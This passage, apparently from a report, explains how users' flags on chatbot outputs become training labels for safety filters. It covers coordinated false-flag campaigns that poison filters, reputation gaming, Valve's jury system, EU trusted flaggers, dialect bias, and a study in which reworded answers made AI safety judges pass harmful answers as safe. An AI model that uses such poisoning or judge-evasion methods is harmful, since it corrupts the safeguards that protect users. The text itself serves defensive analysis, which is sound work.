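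Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, also point out that a group can create a new association more easily than it can erase an existing one, because it can choose a pattern with almost no competing data instead of having to overcome all the ordinary data that support the existing association. Getting a filter to accept a well-known scam should therefore take many more false votes than getting it to accept a scam nobody has labelled yet.

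### Several groups at once

The original theory assumes a single group in perfect agreement, but controversial topics usually attract several groups. Battiloro and colleagues (2026) show that groups attaching the same label to the same pattern count as one large group. Groups working on unrelated patterns don't help each other, so if people split equally among four causes, each cause has a quarter of the strength. Groups of similar size that attach different labels to the same pattern cancel each other out.

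In a simulation, four groups together controlled 40% of 500,000 records. When the groups were similar in size and wanted the same label, their average guaranteed success was 97%. When they wanted different labels, that average fell almost to zero. Battiloro and colleagues then trained real classifiers on altered data, some of it from the US census. One standard method met the guarantee in all 60 tests, and a simpler one met it in 58, but in 17 of the 60 set-ups the formula gave no guarantee.

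Political opponents can end up training a filter to block the same answer. Suppose one group flags a chatbot's answer about abortion law as too liberal, and another flags it as too conservative. Both groups have labelled the answer "harmful", so their flags add up in training. The filter may learn to block the answer even if neither group could have caused this alone. The groups could cancel each other out only if one of them used a button that labels the answer acceptable.

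Competing groups can also interfere with each other in practice. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each with its own pattern and target. In some cases, groups that succeeded almost every time when acting alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when both acted at once. A developer shouldn't count on this interference for protection, since it depends on what the groups do.

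Poor coordination also weakens a group. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups in which some members used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data, in which 10% of members made mistakes, did better than one with 0.5% in which 40% did. The larger group still had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.3% of the data against 0.225%), so the mistakes themselves seem to have done harm. Coordinating flags is probably easier, because members only have to find the right content and press a button, and bots can do both.

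*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives tighter bounds than the 2023 paper and concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action. This may be because the same share of users supplies more examples on a larger platform, so the outcome depends less on chance. But reaching that share also means recruiting more people.

Recruitment is difficult because people can benefit from a campaign without joining it. Hardt and colleagues suppose that each member gains *S* from a campaign with success rate *S* but loses *c* by joining, while outsiders get a fraction γ of the gain. Joining is then worthwhile only if *S* is greater than *c*/(1 − γ). When a platform suppresses a post, everyone who disliked it benefits, so γ is close to 1. If γ is 0.95 and *c* is 0.02, joining is worthwhile only if the campaign succeeds more than 40% of the time. Spammers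 avoid having to recruit anyone by using hijacked accounts.

### Users with a just complaint

The bound holds whether or not the group's labels are true, so it can also help users who flag real harms. Hardt and colleagues present collective action as a legitimate way for people to influence systems that affect them, and suggest that a group might use it to help vulnerable people. *Performative Prediction* cites later work on getting under-represented musicians more exposure on streaming services. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a rare disease, a few dozen patients may be the only people who can recognise the danger, and their flags can change the filter because the topic is rare.

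A limit of one flag per account can also discard many correct labels. Suppose the 40 accounts in the earlier example belong to patients who coordinate their flagging, and each flags 25 answers that really are dangerous. They supply 83% of the flags on their topic, and the limit would discard 960 of their 1,000 correct labels. The flag counts are the same as in the false campaign, so the company can tell the two apart only by looking at other evidence, such as the flagged answers themselves.

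## Checking and weighting flags before they become labels

Someone has to read the flagged answers to tell patients from campaigners. The company has to decide who reads them and how far to trust their judgment. The table compares the main options, which companies can combine.

| Who or what judges the flag | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | Minutes to more than an hour per case | Too few experts to check everything |
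| Juries of users | Recruiting and testing jurors | Jurors vote with the expected majority, or are bots |
| Reputation weights | A steady supply of checked flags | Attackers earn trust first, and scores copy the reviewers' bias |
| Accredited organisations | Staff time, mostly unfunded | They cover only some kinds of harm |
| Another AI model | Computing | It repeats the filter's mistakes |

### How accurate a reviewer must be

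When most flags are wrong, even a good reviewer produces many wrong labels. For example, the chatbot received 550 flags, of which 50 were correct. A reviewer who judges 95% of cases correctly would uphold about 48 of the correct flags but also 25 of the 500 false ones, so about a third of the new "harmful" labels would be wrong.

If a second, equally good reviewer must agree before a flag becomes a label, the share of wrong labels falls to about 3%. This is a good argument for the Chinese rule that a second person must approve every safety label. But the calculation assumes the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If the second reviewer repeated half of the first one's mistakes, about a fifth of the labels would be wrong.

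Expert review can be very slow. The French charity e-Enfance, which runs a helpline for young people and reports illegal content to platforms, spends 60 to 75 minutes on an average report, according to its *Transparency Report 2025*. At that speed, one person would need at least eight months to review one month's 1,200 flags about the small religious community. A chatbot's answers should usually be quicker to judge, because the company already has the conversation, but a pharmacist's time is still expensive.

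Checking a sample is often enough to expose a campaign. If a reviewer checked 20 of those 1,200 flags at random, about 17 would turn out to be false. If the accounts instead belonged to patients with a valid complaint, nearly all 20 would be correct. The company would then know whether to keep the whole batch out of training, but not which individual flags were honest.

### Valve's player juries

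The games company Valve has used players' verdicts on flags in its shooting game *Counter-Strike* as training data. In 2013 it launched a system called Overwatch, in which experienced players reviewed flags against other players. Kotaku Australia quoted Valve's announcement that these "investigators" would decide whether reports were valid and apply temporary bans. The Escapist reported that their verdicts were not yet final during the first trial.

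The *Counter-Strike* wiki on Fandom describes the procedure. When players flagged someone, an automated coordinator chose a match and sent the recording to several investigators. They watched eight rounds from the suspect's point of view, with names and chat hidden to make it harder to punish someone they disliked. They ruled on four charges: help with aiming, help with seeing (such as through walls), other cheating software, and "griefing" (sabotaging one's own team). For each, they chose between "insufficient evidence" and "evident beyond a reasonable doubt". A conviction for cheating brought a permanent ban. If the votes were mixed and inconclusive, Valve dropped the case, according to Rock Paper Shotgun.

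In a 2017 Reddit post quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve wants to take a 'machine learning' approach to Counter-Strike anti-cheat*, Valve said it also wanted a classifier that it could keep retraining, because cheat developers would find the limits of any fixed rule. Valve said in a statement quoted by Rock Paper Shotgun that an early version was already sending cases to the juries.

The classifier, VACnet, learned from the juries' verdicts, according to WIN.gg's *Valve used Overwatch to train machines to combat CSGO cheating*. It examined 140 of a player's shots, including how the player's view moved from half a second before each shot to a quarter of a second after it. It then estimated how likely a jury would be to convict the player, which is not quite the same as detecting cheating.

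In a 2018 talk, McDonald said that juries convicted in 15–30% of the cases players submitted and 80–95% of those VACnet submitted, as reported in PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*. Just after retraining on a new cheat, VACnet's rate could approach 100%, until cheaters adapted. McDonald wrote in the talk's abstract (*Robocalypse Now*, 2018) that regular retraining picked up new cheats within hours, and that the whole approach had made some types of cheating a hundred times rarer.

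These rates measure how often juries agreed with VACnet after it had learned from juries. They leave out every cheater it missed, and Valve could send juries only the cases in which VACnet was most confident. The rates therefore do not show that VACnet was better than players at finding cheaters. McDonald said that subtle cheats remained difficult, and that keeping players' flags let the model learn about new cheats as jurors discovered them. If juries had received only VACnet's cases, they would have seen few cheats of a kind it did not already flag.

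The way Valve scored jurors created another problem. According to Rock Paper Shotgun, jurors gained points for agreeing with the vast majority of other jurors and lost points for disagreeing. A juror who received only VACnet's cases and always voted guilty without watching them would match the verdict 80–95% of the time. A better test is to slip in cases whose answers the company already knows, including many with innocent players.

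Automation also made the verdicts harder to trust. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* covered HestiaNet, an automated juror that a teenager trained on earlier successful reports. It reviewed 14,782 cases in two years, and 14,515 of them ended in a ban of some kind. The reporter was puzzled because this seemed to imply that HestiaNet had found every suspect guilty. Even if HestiaNet was accurate, its votes were a poor source of training data, because VACnet was learning from verdicts partly decided by a model trained on earlier verdicts.

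Amos wrote in *Valve stops hackers abusing CSGO's Overwatch to ban innocent players* that cheaters also used bots to flag chosen players in bulk. Players blamed these bots for the 30-day bans of two well-known personalities, Jacob "Pimp" Winneche and Erik "fl0m" Flom. McDonald announced the end of the practice ("RIP report botting") but didn't explain how Valve had stopped it.

Bots could get an innocent player convicted even by careful juries if they got that player tried repeatedly. Suppose a jury wrongly convicts one innocent player in 100. A player tried over 50 different matches would then have a 39% chance of at least one conviction, assuming the juries erred independently. A company can limit this risk by capping the number of cases per person or by counting earlier acquittals as evidence.

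Valve withdrew the juries in 2023 without giving a reason. Fandom says they were removed in an update on 22 March, though the patch notes did not mention it, while GameSkinny says they were removed at the start of summer. In patch notes from April 2024, reproduced by Maxroll, Valve announced a version for "trusted partners".

In August 2026 Valve began inviting a few ordinary players to review matches again. Понікарчик (2026), in *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2*, reported that their verdicts now train VACnet and do not directly affect the suspect. The new tool is called the VACNet Labeling System, according to PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026). It picks out suspicious moments, so reviewers no longer watch long stretches of a match. They answer four questions about aiming help, seeing through walls, scripted jumping and bot-like behaviour.

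Separating labels from punishment removes one motive for abuse, because a juror can no longer get a particular enemy banned by voting guilty. But verdicts can still lead to bans through the model they train. Hawk Live reports that the game has started to attribute some bans to VACnet, so a group that trained it to treat an innocent style of play as cheating could get many strangers banned. Players' flags also still count in other enforcement. According to Club386's *Valve just banned nearly a million Counter-Strike 2 bots*, Valve said it had used them, together with behaviour detection, to ban 960,000 bot accounts.

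### Giving reliable flaggers more weight

A company that cannot review every flag can give more weight to flags from people whose earlier flags were correct. Facebook did this for false-news flags. In August 2018, The Washington Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news* reported that the company predicted users' trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one. Tessa Lyons, Facebook's product manager for fighting misinformation, said people often flagged stories as false because they disagreed with them or wanted to hurt a publisher. If fact-checkers confirmed that a story someone flagged was false, Facebook might give that person's later false-news flags more weight than those of someone who flagged indiscriminately.

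A Facebook spokesperson told Gizmodo (*Facebook Pushes Back on Reporting About its User Trust Ranking*) that the idea of a centralised reputation score was "just plain wrong" and that the Post's headline was misleading. The score applied only to people who flagged posts as false news. If many trusted users flagged a post, it might move up the fact-checkers' queue, and the company said the score had little other effect. The Post's article had already quoted Lyons as saying that users had no single, unified score, so the dispute was mostly about the headline.

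Facebook's limit on the score's use is sensible. A bad score that only changes the order of a queue wastes reviewers' time or delays a correct flag. If the score decides labels, the filter is trained on the score's errors.

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to calculate such a score. Call a flagger's reliability the probability that their next flag is correct. The company starts with a guess, expressed as *m* imaginary upheld flags and *n* imaginary rejected ones. (Statisticians call this a beta prior.) If reviewers then uphold *s* of the person's real flags and reject *u*:

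estimated reliability = (*m* + *s*) / (*m* + *n* + *s* + *u*)

Suppose *m* and *n* are both 2, so a newcomer starts at 50%. Reviewers upheld eight of the nurse's ten flags, so her score is (2 + 8)/(4 + 10), or 71%. They upheld only one of ten from a man who flags whatever he disagrees with, so his score is 21%. The imaginary flags keep scores from changing too much on little evidence, so someone whose only flag was upheld gets 60%, not 100%.

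Flags become less reliable as harmful outputs become rarer, so a person's score goes out of date when the generator improves. If 71% of the nurse's flags were correct when 1% of outputs were harmful, only about 2% would be correct once that share fell to 0.01%. The company should recalculate scores after each release, or separately estimate how often each person flags harmful outputs and how often they flag harmless ones.

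A company can also use those two rates to combine flags. In the example with 550 flags, a single flag meant a 9% chance of harm. A second flag from a similar user would raise that to 91%, but only if the two people decided independently. Forty accounts following one instruction provide little more evidence than one account, and a formula that treats them as independent will assign almost 100% probability to whatever they report.

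### Learning whom to trust

Flags from trusted users may be the most useful to check right away, but checking flags from new users helps a platform learn whose flags to trust later. In *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2018) describe Detective, an algorithm designed to balance these two aims. Each day, Detective sends a few news stories to an expert, and the platform stops the spread of any the expert finds to be fake. Detective then uses the expert's verdicts to update its estimates of how accurately each user flags.

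Detective uses posterior sampling, which means it draws a random plausible value for users' accuracy and chooses stories as if that value were true, rather than ranking them by its best current estimates. Suppose a newcomer and a veteran both have scores of 50%, but the veteran's rests on 100 checked flags. Under the simple score above, the random draw will put the newcomer's reliability over 70% about one time in five, and the veteran's almost never. The newcomer's flags therefore sometimes reach an expert, whose checks reduce the uncertainty about the newcomer's accuracy.

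In simulations, Tschiatschek and colleagues found that learning how accurate users were was crucial to using their flags well. The method relies on an expert whose verdicts are correct, and such an expert is easier to find for fabricated news than for insults or political bias.

### Earning trust in order to abuse it

An attacker can build a high score with correct flags, then use it to submit false ones. Suppose an account correctly flags 46 obvious scams, which raises its score to 96% from the same starting guess. It then flags accurate answers about a politician. Reviewers would have to reject 46 of these flags before the score fell back to 50%. If they checked only one in ten flags from trusted accounts, the attacker could file about 460 before the score fell that far.

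The company can shorten this period by gradually forgetting old results. If each new verdict reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, seven rejections are enough to bring the score down to 50%. But a short run of bad luck then lowers a careful person's score too. Keeping separate scores for separate subjects would also help, since being right about scams is weak evidence of good judgement on politics. The company would also benefit from continuing to check a random sample of flags from the most trusted accounts. None of these measures protects against an attacker who buys or hijacks an account with a good record and uses it only once or twice.

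The scores also reproduce the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers uphold nearly every correct flag about insults in standard English, but only 40% of correct flags about insults in a dialect they know poorly. A dialect speaker who files ten correct flags gets a score of 43%, which is lower than the score of someone who has never flagged anything. If low scores also send flags to the back of the queue, fewer experts will see the speaker's later flags, and the company will be less likely to notice its error. Facebook's fact-checkers and Valve's majority-voting juries could have passed on their biases in this way. Some systems instead require agreement between groups that usually disagree.

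### Rules that do not reward lying

Reputation scores are meant to identify dishonest people. Another approach is to combine everyone's feedback so that nobody gains by lying, a property called strategy-proofness. Suppose five people rate the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average is 4. If the last person exaggerates and says 10, the average rises to 4.8, which is closer to their honest rating of 6, so they gain by lying. The median, or middle rating, stays at 4.

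*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem for models trained on the preferences of several people. It showed that existing methods are not strategy-proof, and that one person who misreports their preferences can cause a model to serve the group much worse. But it also proved that any fully strategy-proof method must, in the worst case, perform *k* times worse than the best possible policy, where *k* is the number of people.

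The proposed compromise, a cautious form of the median, is only approximately strategy-proof. It approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and samples grow, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

The median can also hide a knowledgeable minority's warning about harm. If four users see nothing wrong with the chatbot's paracetamol dose and the nurse rates it 10, the median will match the four users' ratings. Someone with forty accounts can still shift the median by submitting the same rating from each, so a company has to work out how many people are behind the ratings.

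### Accredited flaggers in the European Union

A platform can also rely on organisations that someone else has vetted, instead of estimating reliability from past flags. Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can name an organisation a "trusted flagger" if it has expertise in identifying illegal content, is independent of the platforms, and works diligently, accurately and objectively. Platforms must then give priority to its notices within its field, but they still decide whether the content is illegal.

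A trusted flagger must publish a report on its notices every year. If a platform shows that an organisation has filed many imprecise or inaccurate notices, the regulator can investigate, suspend the organisation's trusted status during the investigation, and later revoke it.

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend, for a reasonable time and after a warning, the processing of notices from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. Platforms must consider how many such notices the person filed, what share of the total these made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. The rule could catch 40 accounts that each file 25 absurd notices, but it would be much harder to apply to 1,000 accounts that file one each.

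Both articles apply to online platforms, which publish users' content, so a private conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside them. They also concern illegal content, and an answer that gives the wrong dose of paracetamol is dangerous but not necessarily illegal. A chatbot company could still copy the idea by inviting, for example, a poisons centre to flag medical answers.

Similar arrangements existed before the law. The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026) identified 47 voluntary schemes. Platforms ran 31 of them, civil society groups 12 and government organisations four, according to Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*. These schemes often chose flaggers by reputation. The Commission released the study on 29 May 2026 with draft guidelines on awarding,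 suspending and revoking legal trusted flagger status, and invited comments on the guidelines until 10 July.

Accreditation creates a lot of work for flaggers. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers in late 2025, when regulators had accredited only about 50. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Accreditation brought no extra money, and staff often fitted flagging around their other duties. Meta accepted only 20 web addresses at a time, and another platform accepted ten, through a link that expired after an hour. The interviewees might not be typical, since only about 15% of accredited organisations took part, but heise online's *Digital Services Act* reports similar complaints from Germany's consumer federation.

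e-Enfance, which became France's first trusted flagger in November 2024, published how many of its 2025 notices led to removal. The percentages below come from its counts.

| Service | Notices | Removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Telegram | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| Blogger | 63 | 34 | 54% |
| Discord | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% |
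| YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| X | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| Roblox | 7 | 0 | 0% |

(For Blogger, the charity's report gives a rate of 70%, which does not match its own counts.)

The same organisation filed all these notices, so its competence alone is unlikely to explain the differences. The services may have received different kinds of content, and some respond by blocking content only in France or by suspending an account temporarily. They also seem to judge similar notices differently. Under the Bayesian formula above, e-Enfance would get a reliability score of 83% on TikTok and 25% on X. An engineer who treated X's removal decisions as correct would conclude that an expert child-protection charity was wrong three times out of four.

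A platform can also reject a valid flag by mistake. None of the German consumer federation's three reports to the shopping site AliExpress in 2025 led to a deletion, heise online reported, although one concerned a toy banned from sale throughout the EU. Some of the flaggers Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed had reported content under a specific law, but the platform replied that the content did not break its terms of service. For training data, it would be safer to record the flagger's reasons and the platform's decision separately, and have someone examine the cases where they conflict.

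Accredited flaggers are better suited to supplying a small number of well-documented examples than to sorting a chatbot's daily flags. Each can report only within its declared field, and Sekwenz and colleagues warn that a cause will go unrepresented if nobody has the time and skills to take it up.

### Review by another AI model

An AI reviewer can read every flag and the whole conversation around it within seconds, and it can apply a long written policy more consistently than a tired crowdworker. But it may misjudge the same cases as the filter.

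This matters more for flags than for a random sample of outputs, because the filter has already missed any harmful answer that a user flags. Suppose an AI reviewer recognises 90% of all harmful answers, but only 30% of those that the filter misses. Of the 50 correct flags in the earlier example, it would uphold 15. The company would discard the other 35, which are the examples the filter most needs, and would not see the problem in the reviewer's overall accuracy.

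*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models, suggests that such overlaps are common. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors, but so did larger, more accurate models from different companies. Using better models may therefore reduce mistakes without making the remaining ones more independent. The study did not test harm flags, so the overlap there could differ.

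AI judges of safety can also be easy to mislead. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points. By altering the wording specifically to fool the judges, they got some to pass every harmful answer as safe. Newer models may resist these tricks, but people who want harmful outputs approved will keep looking for others.

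A company can make the reviewer's errors less like the filter's by giving the reviewer information the filter lacked. For the paracetamol answer, that could be an official dosing guide. Using another developer's model as the reviewer may also help, though Kim and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on it.

The company also needs an anchor set, a collection of examples that people have labelled without relying on flags or on the deployed system. The company should use this set to measure the AI reviewer's accuracy separately on harmful examples that the filter misses and on harmless ones that it blocks. If the reviewer does badly on either type, people should judge flags of that type instead.

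## Protecting minority speakers when flags are counted

Counting flags can suppress a minority's ordinary speech even if nobody organises a campaign and every flag is sincere. A large difference in size between two groups is enough if people in both are a little quicker to take offence at unfamiliar speech than at their own.

### How a flag threshold favours the majority

Suppose group A makes up 90% of a platform's viewers and group B the other 10%. When people see an ordinary, harmless post from the other group, they flag it 0.4% of the time, perhaps because a joke or a slang word looks hostile to outsiders. They flag their own group's posts 0.05% of the time. The two groups are equally intolerant, but per 1,000 views:

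- a post from B draws 900 × 0.4% + 100 × 0.05% = 3.65 flags
- a post from A draws 900 × 0.05% + 100 × 0.4% = 0.85 flags

If the platform removes posts that get three flags, and viewers decide independently whether to flag, about 71% of B's posts will be removed within 1,000 views, compared with 5% of A's. Even if B writes only one post in ten, its posts will make up nearly 60% of the removals. A filter trained on the removed posts would then learn to treat B's vocabulary as a sign of harm.

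The effect may be weaker on a chatbot, where dialect speakers mostly judge answers to their own questions. But if the company's reviewers mostly belong to group A, they can bring the same bias back when they decide which flags are right.

In a field experiment described in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) reported randomly chosen Twitter posts for hateful conduct, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. We should therefore expect a group whose posts attract more flags to lose more posts, unless reviewers correct for the difference.

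### Early evidence on dialect and removals

The best-known evidence on dialect predates platforms' use of large language models as filters. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on tweets labelled by crowdworkers. One classifier, trained on about 25,000 tweets, wrongly labelled 46.3% of non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white Americans. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because crowdworkers had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier usually gave the same label. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for Black users.

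The researchers then tested whether the labels depended on what the labellers knew. They collected five judgements on each of 1,351 tweets. Crowdworkers who saw only the text judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they pointed out the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, a reviewer who sees a flagged post without context will probably uphold more flags against dialect speakers.

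*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data, so one badly labelled dataset can't explain it. The labellers' beliefs matter too. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective, Jigsaw's widely used toxicity filter, rated anti-Black posts more like people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs than like people who scored low.

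Evidence on removals comes mainly from users' own reports. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

| Group | Had content removed | Had an account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
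| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

Black participants were also more likely than white participants to have lost an account (16% versus 10%), but the difference in content removals was not statistically significant. The researchers recruited extra people from several minorities, and they could not check any reports against the platforms' records. The question also left out removals that people accepted as fair.

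In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues analysed 207 responses from people in the three groups with higher removal rates. Only three described a targeted mass-reporting campaign. The true number could be higher, because people usually can't see who flagged them. But sincere flags and automated filters could explain many of the other cases.

### Newer filters, dialect and reclaimed words

Newer filters still treat dialects differently, both in the harmless prompts they block and in the harmful ones they miss. For *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 4,616 image-generator prompts in five English dialects. One open-source filter blocked 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service almost never blocked harmless prompts,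 but it caught only 30.0% of harmful ones in standard American English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

Kim and colleagues also added random typos to the standard prompts, enough to change them about as much as rewriting them in dialect did, by one numerical measure of meaning. The typos affected the open-source filter much less, so it seems to respond to features of the dialects and not just to unusual text. No native speakers checked the dialect prompts, so the exact rates may not hold for real dialect speakers.

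*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in reward models, which developers use to train generators. These models matched human preferences less well on African American English and often scored it below mainstream English.

A developer who lowers a filter's sensitivity to stop it silencing dialect speakers may leave the same people exposed to abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) makes this argument and reports tests of five open systems in eleven languages. The tests compared how well each system and individual native speakers could tell harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of 55 cases. One system had its highest rates of wrongful blocks and misses in the same language. The study also found that if a developer reports only false positives,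 a language the system understands badly can look the most fairly treated, because a system that blocks nothing in a language has no false positives there.

Reclaimed slurs are especially hard for filters because outsiders use them as insults while members of the group use them with affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and Perspective on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the affected community had judged each post. The models' agreement with the majority judgement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and was lowest for the slur against Black people.

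One filter, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. This result is less damning because WildGuard's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Most of the models date from 2024, and today's strongest models may do better.

Explaining reclaimed language in the prompt helped some models and made others worse. When Chance and Chang added to the prompt for ShieldGemma, a Google filter, that reclaimed language was allowed, its harm scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for insults. It wrongly flagged fewer posts mainly because it gave lower harm scores in general.

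Asking the affected community does not produce one correct answer either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) found very low agreement within each community. Members also judged the same post differently depending on whether they imagined its author as a fellow member or an outsider. For the slur against Black people, Perspective's scores differed from members' judgements by an average of 0.14 when they imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined a fellow member. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited through professional networks for AI researchers, so it can't establish what each community thinks. But a platform that hires one B reviewer to decide what B finds harmful will partly be training on that reviewer's personal judgement.

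### Biased flags or more rule-breaking?

A group may also draw more flags because its members break the rules more often. Haimson and colleagues found some evidence for both explanations. Of the 70 conservatives in their second survey, 14 described having content removed that the researchers judged clearly false. Of the 66 transgender participants, 14 said their posts were removed as "adult" content, although the posts seemed to follow the rules, such as educational material about surgery. The researchers, who describe themselves as politically liberal, had to rely on participants' descriptions of the posts.

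Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet was no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and said that testing this would take a deep understanding of social norms. A platform can check such an assumption by drawing a random sample of each group's posts, flagged or not, and asking reviewers to judge them without seeing the flags. Suppose it samples 10,000 posts from each group, and group B's posts draw twice as many flags as group A's. The table shows two possible reasons.

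| | A's posts | B's posts if flaggers are biased | B's posts if B breaks more rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Rule-breaking posts flagged | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 40 (0.4%) | 120 (1.2%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| Total flagged | 80 | 160 | 160 |

The totals for B are the same under both explanations, but only biased flagging raises the share of B's acceptable posts that get flagged. Both explanations can be partly true, and the same figures would show how much each contributes.

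Reviewers need enough context to judge reclaimed words and dialect, or their own bias will look like extra rule-breaking by B. The platform should also keep each reviewer's verdict. If some reviewers put B's rule-breaking rate at 1% and others put it at 3%, the platform can't tell from this evidence which column is right.

Another test is to change only the group mentioned in a sentence and see whether the filter's score changes. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on five commercial moderation services. Most minority terms raised the hate score, and the effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ terms. Because only the group term changed, differences in how often real people break rules can't explain the change in score, so it must come from the filter. But the test can miss other biases. Google's service often misclassified harmless statements about Muslims,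 yet swapping the identity terms had little effect. The researchers suggest it may have reacted to related words, such as "Islam".

### When a badly served group leaves

People whose posts keep disappearing may give up on the service. The company then has less data about them, and its next model may serve those who remain even worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this process. In each round, the number of users in group *k* changes as follows:

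next round's users = λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ is the group's current number of users, Rₖ is its average loss (a measure of how badly the model serves it), ν(Rₖ) is the share who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. Suppose 1,000 newcomers arrive in each round and the share who leave equals the model's error rate. The group settles at 10,000 users if the error rate is 10% and at 5,000 if it is 20%. If having less data then raises the error rate to 25%, the group shrinks to 4,000.

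A gap can grow even when the groups start equal. In one example, the model has a single setting. The first group's ideal setting is +1, the second's is −1, and each group's loss is the square of its distance from the setting. A setting of 0 serves both equally. But if the first group reaches 55% of users by chance, the setting with the lowest average loss is 0.1. With the retention function in the example, 44% of the first group then stay, compared with 30% of the second. The first group's share rises to about 55.5%, which moves the setting further in its favour. In a simulated classification task, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds the training data contained almost nobody from one of them.

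The fair starting point is unstable if small changes in the groups' shares move the model a lot and users are quick to leave. People with no good alternative platform may stay despite bad service. They may also stop using the words that get them flagged, which removes examples of those words from the data without anyone leaving.

A group that loses users also loses influence through flags. If B falls from 10% to 5% of viewers, its ordinary posts draw 3.83 flags per 1,000 views and A's draw 0.68, so the ratio rises from 4.3 to 5.7. Fewer people also remain to flag abuse aimed at B.

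Hashimoto and colleagues proposed training for the worst plausible mix of users instead of the average one. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, gives more weight to examples on which the model does badly, so developers don't need to know who belongs to which group. It raised the minority's satisfaction in a trial of text autocompletion with crowdworkers. The method is riskier with flags because it could give extra weight to false ones. When a harmless post is wrongly labelled "harmful", a model that correctly classifies it appears to have made a mistake.

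### Counting and sampling by group

The simplest correction is to divide flags by views, so that popular posts are not removed just because more people saw them. This does not correct for the majority's size. In the two-group example, B's posts would still have a flag rate of 0.365%, compared with 0.085% for A's.

The platform could instead calculate separate flag rates for viewers in A and viewers in B, then average them. Both groups' ordinary posts would then score 0.225%, halfway between 0.4% and 0.05%. But each flag from a B viewer would count nine times as much as one from an A viewer. One accidental flag could decide the result for a post with few views, and people organising false flags would have a reason to pose as members of B. The platform would also have to ask users about their identity or guess it from their behaviour, and either could be intrusive.

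Balancing the training data is another option. Kim and colleagues trained a small filter on datasets of equal size with different shares of dialect. With no dialect examples, its accuracy averaged 95% but was only 68% for the worst-served group. With 0.5% of the data in dialect, false-positive rates for dialect and standard English differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. Drawing examples equally from every group during training reduced this to 3.0 points. The results varied a lot between runs, but once dialect made up at least 1% of the data, the gap nearly vanished even without balancing.

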